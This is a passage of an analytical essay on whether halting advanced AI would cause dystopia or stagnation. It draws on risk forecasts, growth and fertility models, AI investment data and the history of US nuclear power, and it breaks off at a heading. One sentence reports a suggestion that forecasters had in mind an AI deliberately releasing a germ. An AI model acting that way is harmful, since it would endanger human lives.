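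A much larger group gave estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. They worked in four stages, first alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so on distant questions the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting other participants' answers. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

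In the biological forecasts that Bridget Williams wrote up with the institute, the median biology expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 from any germ, natural or engineered, at 1.01%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.012%. Ord's estimate of 3.3% is higher than both, partly because it includes permanent ruin as well as extinction and covers twenty more years.

The expert figure is weak evidence, since it comes from only seven people. Fourteen biology experts started the tournament, eight of them graduate students, and the institute had recruited some participants because they already studied existential risk. It also kept these questions out of the team discussions because it feared someone would write down a dangerous idea, so participants didn't have to defend their answers.

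Superforecasters took a pandemic that stops short of extinction more seriously. Rose Hadshar, who compared their AI forecasts with other risks, reports that they put the chance of a biological catastrophe by 2100 at 1.8%, with 1% from natural germs and 0.8% from engineered ones.

From the historical record of natural pandemics, the teams most often estimated a chance of about 0.3% to 0.35% a year that a disease kills more than 1% of humanity within five years, which compounds to between 20% and 24% by 2100. Most forecasters then lowered their estimates because of vaccines, antibiotics and better general health. Engineered germs have no comparable record. Many participants doubted that states would use them, since they are hard to aim and other weapons work better, but those drawbacks would not deter a group that wanted to kill everyone.

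Scientists have also identified a new danger since the tournament. In December 2024, 38 of them warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural organisms. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and plants on a huge scale. The scientists thought nobody could build one for at least a decade and urged colleagues not to try. Their warning makes the lowest estimates from 2022 look less reliable, although it came before anyone had built such bacteria.

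Defences are improving too, and the main ones do not depend on advanced AI. Ord says the fastest vaccine before Covid took ten years to develop, whereas several Covid vaccines were ready within a year. Laboratories can now read all the genetic material in a sample of waste water and might spot a new germ before anyone falls ill. Better filters and germicidal ultraviolet light would clear the air of viruses, including new ones. But governments have been slow to pay for these defences, and Ord found spending on biodefence after Covid disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

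Of the items on Alexander's list, an engineered pandemic is the most likely to cause mass death within a century. If "most likely" means it accounts for more than half of his 50%, he puts the chance above 25%, which is at least seven times Ord's figure and about 25 times the seven experts' figure.

### Economic and technological stagnation

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill put the chance of stagnation this century at 35%, the most likely of four courses he thought the world could take. He defined stagnation as a slowdown in economic growth not caused by a global catastrophe. He argues that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so progress slows once a society can no longer keep multiplying its researchers. Einstein transformed physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, but the Large Hadron Collider cost about $5 billion and required thousands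 of people. Since 1800, research effort has grown at least 500-fold, while productivity has grown no faster than before.

The forecaster Eli Lifland disagreed in a review, *My take on What We Owe the Future*, and put the chance at 5%. Most of the gap comes from their views on AI. Lifland gave transformative AI, meaning AI that drives growth far above its historical rate, an 80% chance by 2100. MacAskill's figures imply about 33%. A forecaster interested in a stop should set those futures aside and look only at the rest:

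| | Stagnation this century | Transformative AI by 2100 | Stagnation if that AI never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 35% | about 33% | 35/67, or about 52% |
| Lifland | 5% | 80% | 5/20, or 25% |

Lifland thinks official statistics miss much of the value of the internet, so research may be more productive than it looks. He also expects new fields to open up more easy discoveries. His example is deep learning, the method behind today's AI, but a stop would largely close that field. Finally, he thinks at least some stagnating countries would try human cloning or genetic enhancement to get ahead. However, Ord said in a podcast interview with Wiblin (2026) that intellectuals a century ago expected everyone to improve the human stock once they knew how, but people no longer wanted to when the ability came.

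Even MacAskill's 52% is a chance of stagnation, not disaster, since people in a stagnant society keep the medicine, machines and knowledge they have. How far growth depends on AI is a separate question. Stagnation does more harm the longer it lasts, because the world remains exposed to other dangers without finding better defences. In MacAskill's illustration, stagnation has a 90% chance of lasting a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of lasting ten thousand years. The average is more than a thousand years, nearly all of it from the unlikely long case. Lifland estimates an average of 600 years and gives the ten-thousand-year case less than a 2% chance.

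### Falling fertility and the supply of ideas

Alexander also lists a collapse in fertility. The economist Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out how a shrinking population could bring stagnation about. People discover ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so a larger population makes each person richer. In his simplest model, knowledge *A* grows at a rate proportional to the number of people *N*, and the population shrinks by a constant fraction *η* each year:

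- growth rate of *A* = *αN*
- *N* = *N*₀*e*^(−*ηt*)

The constant *α* says how many ideas people produce. Fewer people have fewer ideas, so the growth rate of knowledge falls at the same pace as the population. Suppose that knowledge grows by 1% this year and that the population shrinks by 1% a year. Growth will then be about 0.99% next year and 0.98% the year after. These ever smaller amounts add up to a finite total, however long the series continues. In symbols, with *g* for today's growth rate:

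log *A* = log *A*₀ + (*g*/*η*)(1 − *e*^(−*ηt*))

As *t* grows, the last bracket approaches 1 and knowledge levels off at *A*₀*e*^(*g*/*η*). When *g* and *η* are both 1%, this is *e* (about 2.7) times today's level. If income per person rises in proportion to knowledge, it levels off at the same multiple. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, in which living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero.

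His second model adds MacAskill's point that ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of knowledge becomes *αN*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*), where *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and *λ* allows for extra researchers partly duplicating one another's work. Knowledge then levels off at *A*₀(1 + *βg*/*λη*)^(1/*β*). Jones takes two pairs of values from studies of research productivity, *β* = 3 with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 2 with *λ* = 3/4. The first pair gives a limit of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times today's income, and the second gives about 1.9 times.

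Jones says that knowledge covers half the distance to its limit in 85 to 133 years if ideas get harder to find, and in about 250 years if they don't. His formulas give those times for a population that falls by 0.5% a year. At 1% a year they give shorter ones:

| | Population falls 0.5% a year | Population falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get no harder to find | income levels off at 7.4 times today's, halfway after about 250 years | 2.7 times, halfway after about 97 years |
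| Ideas get harder to find | 1.9 to 2.5 times, halfway after 85 to 133 years | 1.6 to 1.9 times, halfway after about 50 to 73 years |

These timelines start only when the population begins to fall. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and be about 10.2 billion in 2100. If it instead fell by 0.5% a year from the peak, it would still be about 8.5 billion in 2123, when Alexander's hundred years end. At 1% a year it would be about 7 billion, the population of 2011. If the population fell by 0.5% a year and ideas kept getting harder to find, knowledge would reach the halfway point sometime between about 2170 and 2220.

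The slowdown could arrive sooner. Researchers are concentrated in countries with low birth rates, and some of these countries' populations are already shrinking. Jones used 2019 United Nations data that put China's fertility at 1.7 children per woman, but the 2024 edition put it at about 1.0. If fertility falls similarly in other countries, world population will peak earlier and fall faster.

But average income never falls in either of Jones's models. It levels off above today's level, because people don't forget what they know. Very small societies can lose knowledge. The economist Michael Kremer noted that Tasmania's technology declined over thousands of years, though he thought this mattered little for the world as a whole. Alexander needs another mechanism to explain how falling fertility would cause poverty. The most plausible is ageing, which Jones leaves out. As the share of retired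 people rises, each worker has to support more of them, and governments may struggle to pay their debts and pensions. This could make rich countries noticeably poorer than they would otherwise have been, but it would have to outweigh decades of growth to leave them poorer than they are now.

Jones also warns that, in a version of the model where people choose how many children to have, a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate can become so stuck that even the best policy can no longer get it out. But a population that merely stopped shrinking would keep producing ideas, and income would rise without limit, though more and more slowly. Groups that have many children might also come to make up most of the population. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades.

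### Illiberal government

Rulers who escape the control of courts, newspapers and voters can seize property, print money and ignore their mistakes. People then invest less and leave if they can. Alexander expects more such governments and more mob politics, and recent evidence supports him. V-Dem, a research institute that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, with 72% of the world's people living in the autocracies.

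Heninger replies in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that political and social trends in most countries look poor over the last decade but wonderful over the last century. He argues that a forecast for the next century should use both. In the 1920s, European empires ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, and women in many countries could not vote. The longer record is more relevant to a hundred-year forecast, but it is only partly reassuring, because it includes two world wars and several totalitarian states, and because much of the improvement came with fast economic growth. If growth stopped, politics might well become more bitter, since one group could gain only at the expense of another.

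Bad government could bring dystopia to many countries within a century, as it has before. A worldwide dystopia would require nearly every country to become dystopian and stay that way. Caplan's guess of a 5% chance over a thousand years comes to about 0.5% per century, if the risk is constant.

### Genetic decline

Alexander's last item is dysgenics, the idea that a population gets worse genetically because people with favourable genes have fewer children. It comes from the eugenics movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and the evidence that dysgenics threatens civilisation is very poor.

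The best-known measurement comes from Iceland, where in 2017 the geneticist Augustine Kong and his colleagues studied people born between 1910 and 1990. They used a score that adds up many genetic variants associated with longer schooling. The average score fell by about one hundredth of a standard unit per decade. At that rate, it would fall by a tenth of a unit in a century, or about four generations.

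Scientists object to reading much into this for several reasons. Such scores predict only a small part of the differences in people's schooling, and part of what they predict reflects the homes people grew up in. The variants that go with having fewer children also differ between places and periods, so nobody can safely project one country's trend a hundred years ahead. For much of the time that the Icelandic score was falling, intelligence test results rose in many countries, often by about three points a decade. Better schooling, nutrition and health evidently mattered far more than any genetic change.

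Test results have since fallen in some places, but in a 2018 study of Norwegian conscripts, the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same fall among brothers. A change in which families have the most children cannot explain a difference between brothers, so the cause must be environmental. Genetic decline could not cause death or dystopia within a century, and it adds almost nothing to Alexander's case.

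### What the estimates add up to

Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over a hundred years at 1 in 6. Subtracting his 1 in 10 for AI leaves 1 in 15 for everything else, half of it from engineered pandemics. The tournament's median forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and from Hadshar and Williams.

| | All causes | AI | Germs | Nuclear war | All causes except AI |
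|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | 16.7% | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| Tournament experts: extinction by 2100 | 6% | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | about 3% |
| Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | 1% | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.07% | about 0.6% |

The last column is calculated by subtraction, so it is only approximate. If AI never came, another disaster would end some of the futures that AI would have ended. Allowing for this raises Ord's remainder from 6.7% to about 7.4%, assuming the risks are independent. The superforecasters estimated the risk from all causes separately, and their estimates for individual dangers add up to less than half of their 1% total.

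The experts put the chance that a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period at 20%, and the superforecasters put it at 9%. The experts attributed 12 percentage points to AI and the superforecasters 2, which leaves about 8% and 7% for other causes. The two groups therefore disagree sharply about AI but hardly at all about the chance of such a catastrophe from other causes. Superforecasters attributed more than half of their 7% to nuclear war, which Alexander does not list. Ord thinks the danger of nuclear war has grown since he wrote his book, though he knows of no established way in which a war with today's arsenals would kill everyone.

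In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander found the tournament's numbers low and was uncomfortable that both groups were so far from his own estimate and Ord's. At the time, he put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. A few months later he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, so he did not hold such figures very firmly.

The tournament is not strong evidence either. Half of the experts dropped out, and 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The tournament's participants were more used to probabilities, but nobody has shown that the format doesn't affect their answers in the same way.

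*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a later paper from the institute, checks 38 short-range forecasts against what happened. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, though both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to how much long-term risk a person expected, so it can't be used to choose between the 3% and 0.6% estimates.

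None of these sources supports a 50% chance of death. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* reports that the forecasting site Metaculus puts the chance of extinction this century, including from AI, at about 4%. If about 7% of futures without AI end in existential catastrophe, as Ord's figures suggest, another 43% must "careen towards Venezuela" to reach Alexander's total. MacAskill's 52% chance of stagnation would cover that 43% only if more than four in five stagnating worlds ended in ruin. With Lifland's 25% chance of stagnation, the total would reach only 32% even if every stagnating world ended that way.

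Venezuela's economy shrank by roughly three quarters between 2013 and 2021, and more than seven million people left the country. This is about as bad as economic decline gets in peacetime, but most Venezuelans survived it and their country can still recover, which would be impossible after extinction. A worldwide decline on this scale would be worse in one respect, because people would have no richer country to flee to or borrow from. But it is much less likely, because nearly 200 governments would have to ruin their economies at about the same time, even though each could see what had happened to the others.

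### Whether anyone would respond

People have time to respond to dangers that take generations to arrive, and sometimes they do, as with climate change. Ord notes that many of the direst predictions assumed very high emissions, and that the world is now clearly below that path, partly because people acted to cut emissions. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes the worst outcomes less likely. Climate change is not solved, but Ord thinks the existential risk from it has fallen.

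Covid is a less encouraging example. Countries cooperated for a few months and then divided along their usual political lines, and the agencies in charge performed worse than Ord had expected. One possible explanation he mentions is that they had lost their skills during decades without a crisis. Falling fertility may also prove hard to reverse, since governments cannot order people to want children and, in Jones's model, delay makes the outcome worse. But of Alexander's dangers, only a pandemic could kill billions of people before institutions could adjust. The others would give people decades to change policies and replace governments.

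Alexander's argument also requires that advanced AI reduce these dangers. This is plausible for stagnation, since machines that did research would replace the missing researchers in Jones's model, but much less clear for pandemics. AI has already helped biologists a great deal. They had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Ord wrote his book, and the program AlphaFold has since predicted 200 million. But faster biology brings new dangers as well as new medicines, and leaves less time to prepare for the dangers. Ord also warns that language models make it easier for malicious people to learn how to build and spread a germ, and will add to the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove the models' ability to help with this.

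Heninger argues that anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous than synthetic biology has no reason to advance AI for the sake of biosecurity. Some of the estimated biological risk may itself come from AI. The tournament's experts rated the risk from engineered germs much higher than the superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar figures for laboratory leaks and for attacks by states or terrorists. Williams suggests the experts may have been thinking partly of an AI that releases a germ on purpose. Stopping AI would remove some of that danger, but not the danger from language models that people already have.

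## Whether AI can stop while the rest of the economy goes on

If growth in the rest of the economy depends on AI, a stop could leave people much poorer than they might have been, even if it avoided both tyranny and collapse. Heninger treats AI as one industry among many. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, written in 2023, he puts the information sector, which includes traditional media as well as information technology, at 5.5% of American output. He suspects that people in the San Francisco Bay Area underrate other new technologies because software dominates their local economy, just as people in Detroit in 1950 would have underrated everything except cars.

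Detroit has lost more than half its population since its peak, while the American economy has grown many times over. Stopping AI might similarly shrink San Francisco while the national economy keeps growing.

Heninger is most excited about fusion and space colonisation. Progress without AI is easier to defend in medicine, since antibiotics and most vaccines were developed without it. A stop would also allow specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which DeepMind built with far less computation than the limit in the 2025 draft treaty. Heninger expects the median person to be much wealthier in a hundred years even without advanced AI.

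His 5.5% is weak evidence for this, because an industry's share of output is a poor measure of how much other industries need it. Utilities make up less than 2% of American output, yet almost every business would close if the power went off. The figure shows that most people work in other fields, but not whether those fields can keep improving without better AI.

### Barnett's comparison with electricity

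Barnett has since argued that stopping AI would eventually mean stopping nearly all economic growth, because AI will account for more and more of it. Advocates of a pause often say that they favour technology and growth, with AI as the one exception, and he argues that this will become less believable as AI's share of growth rises. He compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have threatened progress in most other technologies too.

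Economists call electricity a *general-purpose technology*. Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, writes in *What will AI mean for the labour market?* that such technologies are widely adopted, keep improving and lead to many further inventions in other fields. He thinks AI looks increasingly likely to be one. He adds that it may also make research itself more efficient, which would speed up progress in fields unrelated to computing.

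Barnett goes further than this. He relies on simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour raises growth at least tenfold. Models of this kind usually start from an equation for output *Y*:

*Y* = *A* *K*^(1/3) *L*^(2/3)

Here *K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *L* is labour and *A* is the state of knowledge. If firms double their machines but not their workers, output rises by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. The next doubling costs twice as much and adds another 26%. Investment alone therefore has diminishing returns, and lasting growth in income per head has to come from better knowledge.

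If AI can do everything workers do, firms can build labour as well as machines. Doubling both doubles output, and the diminishing returns disappear. Growth then depends on how fast society builds:

growth rate = *sy* − *δ*

In this formula, *s* is the share of output that people invest, *y* is what a dollar's worth of machines and AI workers produces in a year, and *δ* is the fraction of them that wears out each year. Suppose people invest 30% of output and 10% of the equipment wears out each year. If a dollar of equipment produces a dollar of output a year, the economy grows by 20% a year. If it produces only 40 cents, the economy grows by 2%, no faster than now. For growth to speed up tenfold, the machines and AI workers must therefore be cheap as well as able to replace labour. They might become cheaper quickly, because AI workers could do research and raise *A*, supplying ideas that a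 shrinking population would not.

Pethokoukis (2025) writes that if AI can perform every productive task, output will grow with computing power instead of with the number of people. But most of the income in such an economy could go to the owners of the computers.

Many economists doubt the premise that AI can do every task. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that most of the conditions for an economic "singularity" were far from met. Much of the economy is physical, so machines would also have to take over care work and many kinds of manual work. Suppose half of all work is physical and every product needs some of it. If AI did the intellectual half for free, and everyone who used to do it moved to physical work, output would at most double. Spread over twenty years, that would add at most about 3.5 percentage points to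 annual growth, and then the effect would end.

Robots could remove this limit, and advanced AI might design them. The doubts therefore apply most strongly to AI that can do only mental work, and less to AI that can also run cheap factories full of robots. Daron Acemoglu, another economist, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, but he based this on what AI could do in about 2023, so it is a poor guide to the effects of advanced AI.

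### Stopping early and stopping late

Electricity took a long time to matter. According to *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, only about 5% of American factories ran their machines on electricity at the turn of the twentieth century. By 1930 it supplied almost 80% of manufacturing power. A ban on electricity in 1880 would have done very little harm during the 1880s, when steam, railways and steel drove growth. By 1930 the loss would have been enormous, including refrigerators and radio, and it would later have included computers.

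Barnett's comparison is therefore persuasive about the gains an early ban can prevent in the long run. But people in that unelectrified 1930 would probably still have been richer than their grandparents. They would have missed a great improvement without suffering a decline, which is consistent with a muddled future.

The comparison also assumes a harsher ban than a stop on AI would be. A stop in 1880 on the same terms would have let anyone use that year's generators but forbidden more powerful ones. Today's AI is already more useful than those generators were. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of Americans and 37% of American workers were using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, by August 2025. Businesses could keep finding uses for today's AI for years after a stop.

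How much growth that would bring is uncertain. One reader discussing Barnett's argument predicted growth comfortably above 5% a year even if AI's basic intelligence never rose past its 2027 level, because companies would adapt existing models to robots. A sceptic replied that most pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which companies also need for training and simulating robots. He was fairly confident that robots would replace less than 10% of current manual labour by 2030, with or without a pause.

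If AI had already replaced most workers, a ban on more capable models would not by itself end the fast growth, because companies could still make more copies of the AI workers they had. To end it, governments would also have to limit chips or order companies to switch the AI workers off. By then people would have borrowed money and planned pensions expecting very fast growth, and a fall from 20% a year to 2% would ruin many of them. Barnett is right that stopping does more harm the later it happens, but that is also a reason for anyone who thinks a stop will be necessary to want it early.

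### How much growth comes from AI now

The largest technology firms were approaching $400 billion a year in capital spending in 2025, according to CRE Daily's *Data Centers Power Most Of US GDP Growth In 2025*. For 2026, NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026) gives about $730 billion for the four largest American cloud companies, with $935 billion projected for 2027. The 2026 figure is a little over 2% of American output, though some of the money is spent abroad and some on things other than AI.

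The best-known estimate of how AI investment affects growth comes from Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports his calculation that, excluding investment in data centres and information processing technology, the American economy barely grew in the first half of 2025. Furman subtracted one category from the total, so the figure doesn't show how the economy would have done without the AI boom. He noted that interest rates and energy costs might then have been lower, and other sectors might have grown a little more.

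Other methods give smaller figures. S&P Global compared actual spending with the 2011–2022 trend and found that the boom made American output about 0.5 percentage points larger in the second quarter of 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimated that AI spending accounted for about 0.73 points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about a third (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). Pantheon Macroeconomics put the direct boost at only about 0.2 points.

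*Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* (Ovide, 2026) reports that economists' estimates of AI's share of US growth in 2025 ranged from very little to half or more. Imports explain much of the disagreement. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for imports, so the purchase does not change American output.

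These figures also measure only the effect of building. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so the present boost will fade when the building boom levels off. If the four cloud companies spent $730 billion again in 2027, their spending would add nothing to that year's growth, even with no restrictions on AI. Barnett's long-run argument depends instead on AI making workers and researchers more productive.

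There is still little evidence that AI has raised productivity across whole industries. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) reports that experiments consistently show people doing particular tasks faster with AI. But when the three Federal Reserve economists compared industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI, they found that productivity in each group had followed a fairly steady trend. A programmer who writes code 10% faster does not make the firm 10% more productive if the delay is in testing or sales. The economists conclude that the economy is in a "buildout phase".

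The productivity gains may still come, since those from earlier general-purpose technologies often came years after the investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) had already described the contrast between impressive AI and disappointing productivity statistics. But AI does not yet supply nearly all growth. A stop now would remove a boom in construction and equipment, along with some gains that economists can't yet find in the national figures.

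### Halting new models and withdrawing old ones

A stop halts only the training of more capable models. A withdrawal would switch off the existing ones as well.

After a halt, companies would still need data centres to serve their customers. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the investment strategist Billy Leung argued that a slowdown would hardly change spending on chips and power, and would give companies more time to earn money from what they had already built. *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) also quotes another strategist, Charu Chanana, who pointed out that investors had priced technology shares on the assumption that new models would keep coming at a relentless pace. Both could be right, since a company can keep its customers and still lose much of its market value.

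Investors first reacted on 14 September, when an index of American chip companies fell 6% and shares in SoftBank, which has invested in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2%, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). Chip stocks recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). This was only a mild test, because Amodei was asking for a short, voluntary slowdown and investors may have doubted that it would happen.

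The falls in November were much larger. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, linked the first to midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres. Two weeks later the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 10% in a week. But NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) also attributes the loss to higher interest rates and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, so the whole loss cannot be attributed to regulation.

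Debt is the greater danger. Companies still owe the rent and loan payments on a data centre even if the expected customers never come. NDTV Profit reports that in the September quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more on capital projects than their businesses brought in, and that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases. A sudden halt could push weaker companies into default and pass the losses to their suppliers and lenders.

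Stopping AI would affect households through their savings. *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth stayed flat for a year after inflation, people would spend less and American growth would fall by about two thirds of a percentage point. A fall of about 7% in the S&P 500, a broad index of American shares, would be enough to keep wealth flat.

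To estimate roughly the size of an ordinary shock, suppose that AI investment is 2% of American output, that half of it is spent on imports, and that a halt cuts the investment in half within a year. Production in the United States would fall by about 0.5%. If household wealth also stopped growing, the total loss would be a little over one percentage point of growth, before any further damage from defaults or layoffs. An economy growing at 2% would slow sharply, and a crash in share prices or a wave of defaults would push it into recession.

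If AI investment fell, US imports would fall too, which would offset some of the lost growth. Imports took 2.58 percentage points off growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, told the paper that cooler technology investment would reduce this drag and so "wouldn't be a disaster". The countries that make the chips would have no such offset. By late November, South Korea's main share index had already fallen 48.5% from its peak, compared with 8.1% for the S&P 500.

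Construction workers and AI researchers would be the first to lose jobs, though other employers could hire some of them. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* describes businesses that cannot find construction workers because of the AI boom, and a fall since the start of 2025 in spending on buildings other than data centres. Housing investment fell 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026 because of high mortgage rates, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But moving workers and money into homes and factories takes time, and would be harder in a weak job market. The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*.

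A withdrawal would be much more disruptive than a halt. OpenAI, which was bringing in about $50 billion a year at the end of November, could keep its customers after a halt but not after a withdrawal. Many data centres would lose their main purpose, which would make widespread default far more likely. Firms that had hired fewer junior staff because of AI would have to find and train more. The lasting loss of output would still be modest at present, because AI's contribution to productivity is too small to see in aggregate data. The loss would grow with each year that businesses reorganised their work around the models.

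The dot-com crash of 2000 is a useful comparison for a halt to AI. The American recession that followed lasted eight months in 2001, and unemployment rose from about 4% to just over 6% by 2003. The outcome could be worse if the losses reached the banks, as they did in 2008. Either kind of downturn would be painful, but countries recovered from the earlier ones with their institutions intact.

### What an ordinary century adds up to

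Over a century, small differences in growth matter far more than a recession. The table shows how many times today's income people would have if income per head grew at a constant rate.

| Growth per year | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 3.4 | 11 | 132 |
| 20% | 95 | 9,100 | 83 million |

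World output per person is now roughly $25,000 a year, adjusted for differences in prices. A century of 2% growth would raise it to about $180,000, around twice the American level today. At 1% it would reach about $68,000, close to Germany's level now, and at 0.5% about $41,000, close to Turkey's. Even at 0.5%, the average person would be better off than today, though progress would be hard to notice from year to year.

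American income per head has grown by about 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. This record supports Heninger's optimism. The best argument against him is that growth may have stayed at 2% only because a new general-purpose technology arrived each time an old one was exhausted. If AI is the next such technology, a world that stops it might grow by 1% a year or less, even before the effects of a falling population. Fusion or biotechnology might take AI's place, but neither is certain to.

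The bottom row of the table shows what Barnett's tenfold acceleration would mean. At 20% a year, people would gain as much in eleven years as in a century at 2%. No economy on one planet could keep that up for a hundred years, but even twenty years of it would multiply income 38 times. Anyone who thinks this likely should regard a fifty-year stop as extremely expensive. The cost, though, is forgone growth of a kind that has never happened and that many economists doubt. If growth without advanced AI were only 1% a year, incomes after fifty years would still be about 64% higher than today's.

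## Technologies that were stopped, and what followed

Societies have given up valuable technologies before, and Heninger's forecast of a muddled future depends mainly on how those societies fared. He studied several examples for AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which covers cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mostly on others. His leading example is nuclear power in the United States, which is also the basis of the 1978 thought experiment that opens his essay.

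### How American nuclear power stalled

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, forecast that it would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. Heninger notes in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that the commission had previously forecast even more. The actual share levelled off at about 20% in the late 1980s. The capacity forecasts were even less accurate. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that the commission's low forecast for 2000 was 850 gigawatts, which a successor agency cut to 625 in 1975. By 2024 the country had 94 reactors with a capacity of nearly 97 gigawatts, according to the Energy Information Administration's *The United States operates the world's largest nuclear power plant fleet*.

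Heninger writes that the United States built no new plants between 1978 and 2023, but he explains in a footnote that he is counting from the start of work on one plant to the end of work on another. The gap in new construction was about 35 years, from 1977 to 2013, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Companies kept finishing the plants they had already begun during that time. Nuclear power supplied about 13% of American electricity in 1979, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power in the Coming Decades* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors. Its share therefore grew by half after companies stopped beginning new plants.

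Reactor orders collapsed before construction did. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* reports that Westinghouse and General Electric received 115 reactor orders from 1970 to 1974 and only 13 from 1975 to 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment (1984), in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, told Congress that electricity companies had cancelled more than 100 reactors since 1972.

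The nuclear power industry had friendly overseers for its first two decades. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes an alliance between the electricity companies, the Atomic Energy Commission and the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy, each of which gained from leaving things as they were. In the early 1960s, local protesters stopped a planned plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and similar protests grew into national organisations. In the 1970s, new campaign groups and ambitious politicians broke up the alliance, and in 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation.

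The campaigners never won a national decision against nuclear power, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Instead, increasingly strict rules held it back by making plants more expensive to build. After accidents such as the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, regulators wrote new rules, and builders often had to redo work on half-finished plants to comply. For example, pipes had been held in place with simple metal supports that cost a few hundred dollars each, but new earthquake rules in the late 1970s required shock absorbers that cost many thousands. Steel supports for a nuclear plant cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for other buildings, almost entirely because of extra checks and paperwork.

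Together, these changes made nuclear plants slower and more expensive to build. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, builders needed 3.5 hours of manual labour per kilowatt of capacity for a plant started in 1967, and 21.6 hours for plants due in 1982–85. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger's case study of nuclear power, estimates that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

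Regulators had little reason to loosen the rules. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, one of Heninger's colleagues points out that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for refusing something good. The slowdown also sustained itself, because companies that built fewer plants had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity had cut the cost of new plants by a roughly constant fraction.

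### How much of this was regulation

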